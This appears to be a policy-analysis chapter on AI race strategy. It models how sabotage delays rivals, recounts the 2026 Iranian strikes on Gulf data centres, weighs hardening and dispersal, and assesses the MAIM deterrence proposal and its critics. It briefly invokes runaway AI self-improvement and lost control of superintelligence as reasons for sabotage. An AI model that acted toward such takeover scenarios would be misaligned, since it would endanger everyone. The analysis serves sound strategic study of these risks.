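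A delay of 2.4 months would not close a seven-month gap, but it can still matter because nobody knows exactly when either side will reach a given goal. Suppose the actual gap follows a bell curve centred on the expected gap, with a two-thirds chance of being within six months of it.

| Expected lead | Trailing side's chance of finishing first | After delaying the leader by 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|
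| 1 month | 43% | 59% |
| 7 months | 12% | 22% |
| 12 months | 2% | 5% |
| 24 months | About 0% | About 0% |

The same delay raises the trailing side's chance of winning by 16 percentage points when the lead is one month, by 10 when it is seven months, and not at all when it is two years. For a prize worth 1,000, a side seven months behind would gain about 100 from the attack, before counting retaliation. Theft could make the attack more valuable, because a delay gives the trailing country more time to use what it steals. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

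A leading government can also use a delay to lengthen its lead or to negotiate. Braut-Hegghammer's question about strikes on nuclear programmes applies here: "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" If a state delays its rival by two months and uses that time to prepare the next strike, it has gained very little.

Short leads between companies limit what an attacker can gain from hitting one of them. If the second-best American company is two months behind the best, a strike that permanently ended the best company's programme would delay the United States by about two months. To gain more, the attacker would have to hit several companies at once. The attackers in Iran similarly had to hit several sites, and they still missed the uranium.

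## The 2026 attacks on Gulf data centres: attack and defence

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel resumed their attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the strikes as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres in any conflict. They are a real case to compare with the rough replacement times given above for AI projects.

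### The strikes and the outages

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which are separate enough that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others. The UAE region has three zones.

Amazon first reported that "objects" had struck one zone at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire, according to a notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. A day later Amazon blamed drones. Its notices, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describe direct hits on two facilities in the UAE and a strike near a third in Bahrain. Water from the firefighting added to the damage. Two of the three UAE zones barely worked, and some services in the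 third failed because they depended on the other two. Banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software went down across the region.

On 2 March Amazon expected repairs in Bahrain to take at least a day. Iran struck an Amazon site there again on 1 April (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026). On 30 April Amazon wrote that the UAE region still could not reliably support customers' applications (notice quoted in w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*). On 15 September it gave up on recovering data held only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). It also gave up on data held only in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what its services could withstand (BolNews, *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*). Amazon promised its next Bahrain update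 for early 2027.

By then, most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The buildings were out of service for more than six months, which fits the earlier estimate of months to two years, though Amazon had little reason to hurry repairs in a war zone.

### Why Iran attacked

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the American military. The Iranian news agency Fars claimed that the Guards had chosen the Bahrain site to learn what part such centres play in enemy military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its computing on AWS, and Kahn cites reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude, which also runs on AWS, to help identify targets in Iran. It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of that work.

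The Bahrain claim may be partly boasting. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, attribute the March damage there to debris from a downed drone. AFP reported in ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) that stray weapons also hit Gulf cities at the time. But chance is a poor explanation for the direct hits on two separate Amazon facilities in the UAE and the later attack in Bahrain.

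Later statements give similar reasons. In July the Guards claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain with cruise missiles in reply to American strikes on an Iranian nuclear power plant. AzerNEWS reported the claim in *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* but could not verify it. According to NDTV, Tehran regards any site the American military uses for strikes on Iran as a legitimate target.

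Iran also threatened a project built specifically for AI. Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other American firms, is a $30 billion computer cluster near Abu Dhabi. It will draw one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report. By late October Iran had not struck Stargate, but its officials were repeating their threats.

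One of those threats came from the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf. He told Gulf governments, funds and firms to give no money, land or energy to AI companies "aiding invasions", as quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). If they obeyed, AI construction in the Gulf would slow, but his demand concerned companies giving military help to Iran's enemies. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), a partisan account, likewise presents the damage to Emirati plans as a consequence of hosting American forces.

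There is no public evidence that Iran wanted to slow the development of AI. It may well have wanted to hinder the use of AI against it, which is an ordinary aim in war. Iran has no leading AI programme, so in a share contest for AI dominance it would gain nothing by damaging the leaders. Although the attacks are good evidence of how easily a state can disable data centres, they are weak evidence that competitors in an AI race will attack one another.

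### One site under attack

Contest theorists treat an attack on a site as a small contest of its own. The defender spends x on protection and the attacker spends y. In the share form, the chance of a breach is

y/(x + y)

If the defender spends 9 for every 1 the attacker spends, the site survives 90% of the time. If a breach is worth 100 to the attacker, the attacker's best reply to each level of defence is the same as competitor A's in the first share contest above.

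Hardening, meaning spending to make a project harder to disrupt or quicker to restore, always lowers the chance of a breach here. When defence spending is low, though, increasing it also makes the attacker spend more, because an attack that was likely to succeed becomes a close contest. The attacker spends 16 against a defence of 4, but 24 against a defence of 16. Only strong protection makes the attacker spend less, and in this example the attacker gives up once the defence costs as much as the breach is worth.

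### When one breach is enough, and when one survivor is

Suppose a defender has five sites, each 90% likely to survive, and that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If the defender needs all five, its chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it needs only one, it fails only when all five fall, which happens once in 100,000 cases, so its chance of success is 99.999%.

An AI developer can face the threat of both destruction and theft of its model weights, and each extra copy reduces the first risk but increases the second. If the developer keeps copies at five sites, the weights are almost certain to survive an attempt to destroy them. But a thief needs only one copy, and if each site independently has a 90% chance of keeping thieves out, the chance that nobody steals the weights is 59%.

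Derek Clark and Kai Konrad, in *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007), study how much each side would spend when the attacker needs one breach and the defender must hold every site. Each site is a separate share contest. When both sides fight everywhere, the ratio of their spending at each site equals the ratio of their stakes. If holding all five sites is worth 900 to the defender and a breach is worth 100 to the attacker, the defender spends about 53 per site and the attacker about 6. Each site then survives 90% of the time, but all five survive only 59% of the time, even though the defender spends 266 in total and the attacker 30.

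A defender with less at stake does worse than those figures suggest. Protecting one site does little good if another is likely to fall, so a steady defence of n sites is worthwhile only if the defender values success at least n − 1 times as much as the attacker does, or four times as much for five sites. Below that ratio, the defender sometimes leaves its sites unprotected. If the defender needs only one site to survive, a steady attack on all five is worthwhile only if the attacker values success at least four times as much as the defender does.

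Dan Kovenock and Brian Roberson, in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, assume instead that whoever spends more at a site always wins there. An attacker that needs only one breach then attacks at most one site, chosen at random, while the defender has to consider them all. If the defender needs only one site to survive, it can put all its protection into one, provided the attacker can't tell which. For a developer, this favours a well-guarded backup at an undisclosed location over moderate protection everywhere.

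### Attacks that succeed or fail together

The 99.999% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the sites survive or fail independently. Sites can share a power grid, an air defence system or a software flaw, and an attacker can launch everything at once. If there were a 5% chance of an event that destroys all five sites together, the chance that at least one survives would fall to about 95%, even if each site's overall chance of survival stayed at 90%.

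| Sites the defender needs | Independent attacks | 5% chance of a shared disaster | Sites always fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 72% | 90% |
| At least four | 92% | 93% | 90% |
| At least three | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| At least one | 99.999% | 95% | 90% |

Dependence between site failures helps a defender that needs every site, because failures tend to happen together and there are more occasions on which nothing fails, but it badly hurts a defender that needs only one site to survive. A 5% shared risk raises the chance of losing every site from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, and adding a sixth or seventh site would hardly reduce that chance.

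Amazon's zones guard well against ordinary accidents. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in any given week, and the failures were independent, two would fail in the same week about once in 65 years. In a war the failures are not independent, because an enemy that has hit one zone is likely to try another. The UAE region also needed more than one surviving zone to work normally, because its zones were linked. For customers with backups on another continent, the risks of losing the original and the backup were much closer to independent.

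### What hardening does to the race

Hardening uses money, electricity and engineers that a developer could otherwise put into productive effort. Suppose A and B each have 100 to spend in a share contest for a prize of 100, and B can pay 4 for an attack that would halve A's output if it succeeds.

| A spends on hardening | Chance the attack succeeds | A's chance of winning, no attack | A's chance of winning, if attacked | B's gain from attacking |
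|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 43.3% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 47.4% | 45.7% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 5% | 44.4% | 43.7% | 0.8 |

If A is unprotected, B attacks, since a gain of 6.7 exceeds the cost of 4. If A spends 10 on hardening, B does not attack, and A wins 47.4% of the time instead of 43.3%. Spending 20 is a mistake, because the first 10 already removes B's reason to attack. When A hardens, B's chance of winning still rises by 2.6 percentage points, even though B does not attack. If both sides harden by 10, their chances are equal again, but their combined output falls from 200 to 180.

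A credible threat can raise a rival's costs even if nobody carries it out. Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after Iran started firing on its Gulf neighbours, and they are now considering expensive changes to a campus that Iran has threatened but not attacked. Protecting one site can also move an attack to another. An attacker that wants to hurt American technology companies in general will choose the least protected building, so one company's air defences may leave its neighbours worse off.

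### Building up and tearing down

Clancy and Naugle model growth and attack together. Two nations each build up AI computing power, which depends on processors, electricity, water, data and skilled staff. When one of these runs short, the nation invests in more of it, and the new supply arrives after a delay that varies by input. Each nation can also degrade the other's inputs through physical attack, hacking, economic pressure or propaganda. The competition is symmetrical, and both nations choose how much to build and what to damage.

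Computing is limited by its scarcest input, so an attacker can do more damage by targeting that input. If a nation has processors for 100 units of computing and electricity for 80, destroying a fifth of the processors does not reduce its computing, while cutting the electricity supply by a quarter reduces it from 80 to 60. An attack on a cheap target can therefore disable expensive equipment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly noted of the Amazon strikes that an attacker can take a data centre offline by knocking out some of its cooling units.

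Clancy and Naugle's model is a set of cause-and-effect diagrams that they have not yet simulated. Their curves, in which AI capability grows fast and then levels off as resources run short, are hypotheses. Without numbers, the model can't show whether an attack on electricity delays a rival more than one on processors, or whether two nations that both attack reach a stable balance or keep escalating. Clancy and Naugle plan a version with numbers, and they leave poisoned training data and tampered chips for later work.

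### Protecting large AI sites

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that states cannot defend large AI sites against a determined rival. The Gulf strikes partly support this claim. Cheap drones disabled facilities belonging to Amazon, the world's largest cloud company, and a month later Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again. But these were civilian buildings whose fences and cameras protect against intruders on the ground, so the strikes show little about a site with its own air defences.

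The UAE's plans would be a better test. Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres spread across the country. Officials are also considering underground construction, interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. Reuters could not establish what this would cost or how long it would take. G42 said work on the campus was going as planned.

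Dispersal reduces computing performance and costs more money. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and that large training runs work best when the chips sit close together. Suppose splitting one site into five reduces useful computing by 10%, and an attack hits one site and has a 50% chance of destroying it. On average, an attack would leave 50% of the original capacity with one site and 81% with five. Without an attack, the figures are 100% and 90%. Dispersal therefore preserves more computing on average only if the chance of an attack is above about 24%. A developer that could not survive losing everything would disperse at a lower risk.

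Burial has probably protected much of Iran's highly enriched uranium in the same war. Uranium can sit in a sealed tunnel, but a data centre needs a huge supply of electricity and has to get rid of the same amount of heat, so its power lines and cooling equipment would still be partly above ground. The Emirati planners are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data, which need far less space and power than training a large AI system.

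An interceptor missile can be worth buying even if it costs far more than the drone it shoots down, because its cost should be compared with the value of the target. An extra billion dollars for interceptors would add about 3% to the price of Stargate's first phase. Whether they would work depends on the attacker, since defences that stop most Iranian drones might fail against the best Chinese or American missiles. Those missiles, however, would have to reach targets deep inside the other country, whereas Iran is just across the Gulf from the Emirates.

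Idle spare chips are poor insurance. If a developer has a 10% chance each year of losing a fifth of its chips for a year, its expected loss is 2% of its computing, whereas keeping a fifth of its chips in reserve would take 20% out of use. Chips that serve customers in ordinary times and switch to training after an attack cost much less. Spare transformers and cooling units also make more sense to stockpile than processors, because they are cheap compared with the equipment they keep running and go out of date more slowly.

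Given these measures, "cannot be defended" is too strong, although they would not make a large site safe from a major power. Developers can probably protect their knowledge and files at moderate cost, and can limit how much of their computing capacity a single attack destroys. MAIM depends on the separate question of how far this weakens a threat to sabotage a rival's project.

Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, despite higher insurance costs and some delays. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive at a state AI company as saying that work on Stargate "never stopped". Stargate's first 200 megawatts are nearly finished at the location shown in the Iranian video, and the plans to disperse apply mainly to the unbuilt phases.

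## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: when a threat of sabotage deters

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project because of what the project might produce, in the hope that the rival never starts it and the threat never has to be carried out. Iran, by contrast, said it struck Amazon's data centres because of how the American military used them.

### The proposal

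Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will respond to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, when they published the proposal.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think states already have reason to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might build weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps even weapons that disable nuclear arsenals. If it lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. Its rivals would therefore rather stop the project than wait for the outcome, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think they could, because the largest projects need huge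 data centres that are hard to hide or defend. They describe MAIM as the situation the great powers are already in, and their recommendations are meant to make it more orderly.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow very quickly.

The measures they describe form a ladder that starts with espionage. A state that knows what its rival is building could then try covert sabotage, for example by recruiting an insider to tamper with training data. Open cyberattacks on power or cooling equipment come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary. Threats against targets unrelated to AI are at the top. Climbing slowly gives the rival several chances to back down.

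The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas a state practising MAIM acts before its rival finishes its project, as the United States did against Iran's nuclear programme. They also want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can agree on limits they can verify.

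Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think the differences are fatal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven things that made nuclear deterrence reliable:

- a clear red line, meaning an act that everyone knows will bring a response
- attacks that the victim can see coming
- certainty about who attacked
- weapons that survive a first strike
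- retaliation that almost surely succeeds
- weapons that do not act on their own
- a shared understanding of all this

They think AI rivalry clearly lacks four of these (the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and are unsure about the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are standards for retaliation. That is a fair reply on attribution and surviving a first strike, since a state that acts first needs neither. But that state still has to detect its rival's project in time and damage it enough, and the rival has to know roughly what would provoke sabotage.

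### Three conditions

Suppose a state can race for a prize of 100 by running a project that costs 10. If a rival's attack succeeds, the state wins nothing and suffers a further loss of 20. Holding back is worth 0. Let d be the chance that the rival detects the project in time and s the chance that its attack then succeeds. The expected payoff from racing is

100 × (1 − d × s) − 20 × d × s − 10 = 90 − 120 × d × s

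The threat deters only if the racer expects to do worse by racing, which requires d × s to exceed 90/120, or 0.75. A rival that detects 90% of projects (d) and succeeds in 80% of its attacks (s) stops 72% of projects, which is slightly too few. The 0.75 threshold assumes the racer is sure that the rival will attack any project it detects. If the racer sees a one-in-five chance that the rival will not attack, d × s has to exceed 0.94.

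The threshold depends heavily on the stakes.

| Change to the example | Share of projects the rival must stop |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Prize of 1,000 | 97% |
| No loss from an attack beyond the project itself | 90% |
| Loss of 100 from an attack | 45% |
| Restraint worth 30 | 50% |
| Restraint worth −30 | No share is enough |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, doubts that sabotage can stop enough projects. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds harm elsewhere. Denial is usually more stable. But in the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, in which players act out a US–China AI race, sabotage slowed both sides but never halted either. If sabotage only slows projects and the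 prize is world dominance, deterrence also requires punishment, as in the row with a loss of 100, and punishment carries more risk of escalation.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, make a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try to finish it. In the table, this assumption raises the threshold to 90%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because the state has to spend money protecting itself and reveals its intentions by doing so. They also doubt that any state would race whatever the consequences if it foresaw the response. The point about spending is convincing, but it shows that the threat slows a racing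 state without necessarily deterring it.

The threat must also be credible, meaning that the rival would really want to carry it out:

chance that the attack succeeds × harm averted > direct cost + chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation

Suppose the rival expects to lose 100 if the racer wins, and its attack would succeed 80% of the time. Attacking then averts an expected loss of 80. The attack uses resources worth 5, and a 30% chance of retaliation that does 100 in damage adds an expected loss of 30. The total is 35, so the rival attacks. If the racer has promised retaliation and the rival puts the chance at 80%, the total rises to 85 and the rival does not attack.

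Wildeford and Delaney stress the danger of nuclear retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If nuclear war is a loss of 10,000, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 100, which outweighs the 80. But a government that thought domination by a rival was almost as bad as nuclear war would still attack. The disagreement over credibility is therefore largely about how leaders compare these two outcomes, and nobody outside their governments has good evidence of how they do.

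Finally, restraint must be safe. A state that expects an attack whether or not it races has little reason to hold back. Take the case in which a successful attack does damage of 100, and suppose the rival stops half of all racers. Racing is worth 50 − 50 − 10 = −10 and restraint is worth 0, so the threat deters. Now suppose the rival also hits one in five of the states that hold back. Restraint is then worth −20, so racing is the better choice. Deterrence depends on the extra risk that a state takes on by racing. For the same reason, false accusations after cyberattacks weaken deterrence.

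Holding back is also dangerous if the other side races. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all kinds of thinking.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

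Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If a lone racer loses everything more than a quarter of the time, its expected payoff falls below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so restraint can hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one-quarter threshold is just an illustration. It is much lower than 75% because mutual restraint here is worth almost as much as victory. The threat of sabotage deters A only if A believes that B is holding back, because if B is racing, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing.

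Four practical problems can each undermine all three conditions.

| | Racing must not pay | The threat must be credible | Restraint must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear red lines | The racer advances in steps too small to provoke anyone | No single step does enough harm to justify an attack | A cautious state may cross a line it did not know about |
| False alarms | Racing adds little to a risk that everyone faces | The attacker can't be sure the project is dangerous | The rival attacks harmless projects |
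| Hardening | Attacks fail more often | An attack achieves too little to repay its cost | The rival attacks before the work is finished |
| Short time to act | The project finishes first | Leaders have no time to climb the ladder | The rival strikes on weak early evidence |

### Where the red line is

A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI systems improve gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. Suppose a racer divides its project into ten steps, each of which adds 10 to the harm its rival expects. An attack with an 80% chance of success would reduce the expected harm from any one step by 8, but the rival would lose 35 by attacking. A rival that judges each step separately never attacks, even though the ten steps together add 100 to the expected harm.

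Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion. They think a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people would clearly justify disruption. MIRI thinks this line is too close to the danger. It also thinks foreign spies would struggle to see it, because developers themselves have trouble predicting what a new system will be able to do. A system trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and its abilities can keep growing after training as people connect it to new tools.

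Other lines are vaguer. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superhuman ability in hacking or making biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks said "it would depend".

He and Khoja argue that some vagueness is useful. Nobody knows how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). NATO countries have not published a rule for when they would shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

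In the ten-step project, if each step carries a 15% chance of a successful attack, the racer faces an 80% chance of failure at the start and stays out. But a racer that has already completed five steps, through luck or its rival's hesitation, faces only a 56% chance of failure in the remaining five and has already paid half the cost. Racing on is then worth about 28. To keep deterring it, the rival would have to raise the risk to about 27% a step from there, or to 83% if only the last step remained. So vague red lines can work if the response becomes much more certain as the project advances. This favours the escalation ladder, as long as the rival actually escalates.

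### False alarms and inspections

Suppose that five of every hundred large AI projects are bids for dominance. A rival's spies flag 90% of those bids and 10% of the harmless projects. On average they flag 14 projects, of which 4.5, or 32%, are bids for dominance. In the example above, an attack averts a loss of 80 but brings a loss of 35, so it is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 44% sure. A sensible rival would therefore not attack flagged projects, and a racer who understood this would not be deterred. If the rival attacked them anyway, about two thirds of its attacks would hit states that had not bid for dominance.

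Halving the rate of false flags to 5% makes a flag right 49% of the time, which is enough to make the threat credible. That modest improvements in monitoring can have this effect is a good argument for the inspections that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. They suggest that AI systems could check data centres without revealing commercial or military secrets.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find one another's progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes. MIRI adds that the argument for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs the information from inspections to make a precise threat. The only alternative MIRI sees is to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which it considers close to blackmail.

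Inspections may offer a gentler alternative to sabotage. A state with a harmless project has something to gain from them, because inspectors can clear it, while a state seeking dominance does not. If the harmless states open their sites, refusing inspection becomes evidence of a bid for dominance, so the original threat of sabotage does not have to be precise. But harmless states also have reasons to refuse, such as the fear that inspectors will steal technology or identify targets for attack.

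Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, thinks constant mutual scrutiny would itself be dangerous. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the critics' warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the dangers critics blame on MAIM come from racing towards superintelligence. They say that without an agreed escalation ladder, frightened states would strike earlier and with less warning.

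They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a doctrine can still ease or worsen it. They ask states to leave their projects exposed to sabotage, which helps deter states that race but makes a false alarm more damaging to the others.

### Hardening and the time left to act

Hardening data centres weakens MAIM by making an attack less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider it a poor option for a racer, because burying a large AI data centre would take years longer than building one on the surface, cost far more, and still leave it open to sabotage by insiders. They want large data centres built in remote places instead, so that an attack would kill few people.

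Even a plan to harden a project can provoke an attack. Suppose a state is 45% sure that its rival's project is a bid for dominance, an attack today would succeed 90% of the time, and the other figures are unchanged. Attacking now gains 0.45 × 90 − 35, or 5.5. Waiting to learn whether the project is a bid for dominance, and attacking only if it is, gains 0.45 × 55, or about 25, so the state waits. Now suppose the rival is moving its project underground, where an attack would succeed only 30% of the time. A later attack would avert an expected loss of 30 but bring a loss of 35, so the state would never launch it. Waiting now gains nothing, so the state attacks at once, although the project is more likely than not to be harmless.

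Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress, and commit itself to massive retaliation. They call this risky but think it might be no riskier than MAIM without clear rules. The example suggests that hardening is safest if it starts long before a rival is worried enough to attack.

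How long sabotage delays a project matters as much as whether it works. In the earlier example, a leader seven months ahead had an 88% chance of finishing first. If a rival is certain to attack, the leader spends 10 on the project and loses another 20, so it still gains from racing as long as its chance of winning stays above 30%. A single attack would have to delay the leader by about ten months to push its chance below 30%. A six-month delay, Delaney's test of whether sabotage has had a real effect, would leave its chance at 57%.

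A rival can try again if its sabotage fails and there is time. Suppose the rival detects 90% of projects, and each sabotage attempt takes two months to prepare and has a 40% chance of ending the project.

| Time between detection and success | Attempts | Share of projects stopped | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 | 36% | 47 |
| 4 months | 2 | 58% | 21 |
| 6 months | 3 | 71% | 5 |
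| 8 months | 4 | 78% | −4 |

The argument therefore depends heavily on the speed of an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja understand critics to fear that it could last only days or weeks. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if those projections are wrong. But "months" is too imprecise to settle the question, since two months and eight months give opposite answers in the table.

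Time pressure also affects people's judgement. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and those who believed the first mover would keep a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. A crisis over a recursion would combine that belief with very little time.

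### Whether states would follow the logic

Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the prediction into three claims:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. He gives this about 70%.
- If so, China will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. He gives this about 60%.
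- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60%.

Multiplying Delaney's figures gives about 25%. Raising each by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so an error in the last figure would also affect the one before it.

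He doubts the first claim partly because even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear warhead, and the few that survived could still destroy cities. Chinese officials may also be more sceptical than American ones that current methods lead to superintelligence. China might also expect to catch up quickly by copying or theft. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that it is only about six months behind. One reply to their article counts stealing a trained system as a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap that makes the leader dangerous. A thief with far fewer chips would gain less from it.

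The strongest reason to expect sabotage is that the United States can't easily reassure China. It could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. Delaney mentions building the promise into the AI system, but doubts that Washington would constrain itself that much.

Current norms weaken the threat, because governments regard training an AI system as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and rightly point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. But nuclear deterrence took hold after people had seen what the bombs did to two cities, whereas officials would have to accept MAIM before anyone had seen what superintelligence can do.

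The most likely saboteur may also be Russia rather than China. Delaney singles out Russia, as do Hendrycks and Khoja, because its AI industry is too weak to compete and it would lose little if everyone's progress stopped. Threats from several countries would make sabotage more likely, unless each country left it to the others.

For Delaney, whether MAIM is desirable depends on three judgements: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to control superintelligence without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. Someone might accept some risk of war to get a long pause if they think control is nearly impossible without one, but not if they think control is fairly easy.

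### Alternatives to the threat

MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to when a state makes advanced chips or gathers large numbers of them in data centres. Factories and data centres are easier to see than research, and an early line leaves more time to act. But states would also give up useful, harmless AI. If that made restraint worth −12 in the first example, the rival would have to stop 85% of projects instead of 75%. The earlier line could still be better, because detection should improve by more than that.

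Mazarr rejects preventive attacks altogether. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment offers anyone absolute power. He instead proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on rivals' progress, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and above all make its infrastructure and society harder to damage.

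Resilient Equilibrium is much better than MAIM at making it safe for states to hold back. It does little to make racing unattractive, because Mazarr thinks no race could give anyone lasting dominance. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work, and that all this could change if a sharp threshold appeared. In that case, his policy would leave states with well-protected AI projects and no agreed way of stopping one another.

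Mazarr's former co-author Karl Mueller develops a similar idea with David Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

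In the terms used above, Rideout reduces the prize. If good defences cut what a winner could gain from 100 to 40, a rival would need to stop only half of projects to deter racing. But the rival would also expect less harm from losing. If that harm also fell to 40, its attack would avert 32 and cost 35, so it would no longer attack, and some states would race. The race would matter less because losing it would be bearable. All this depends on whether defences can blunt superintelligence, the point on which Hendrycks and his co-authors are most pessimistic.

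*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats sabotage as one option among several. It divides the race between the United States and China into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might try to stop China from building AGI. He thinks Washington should consider even military strikes on Chinese data centres. He also recommends preparing to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels on AI with Beijing.

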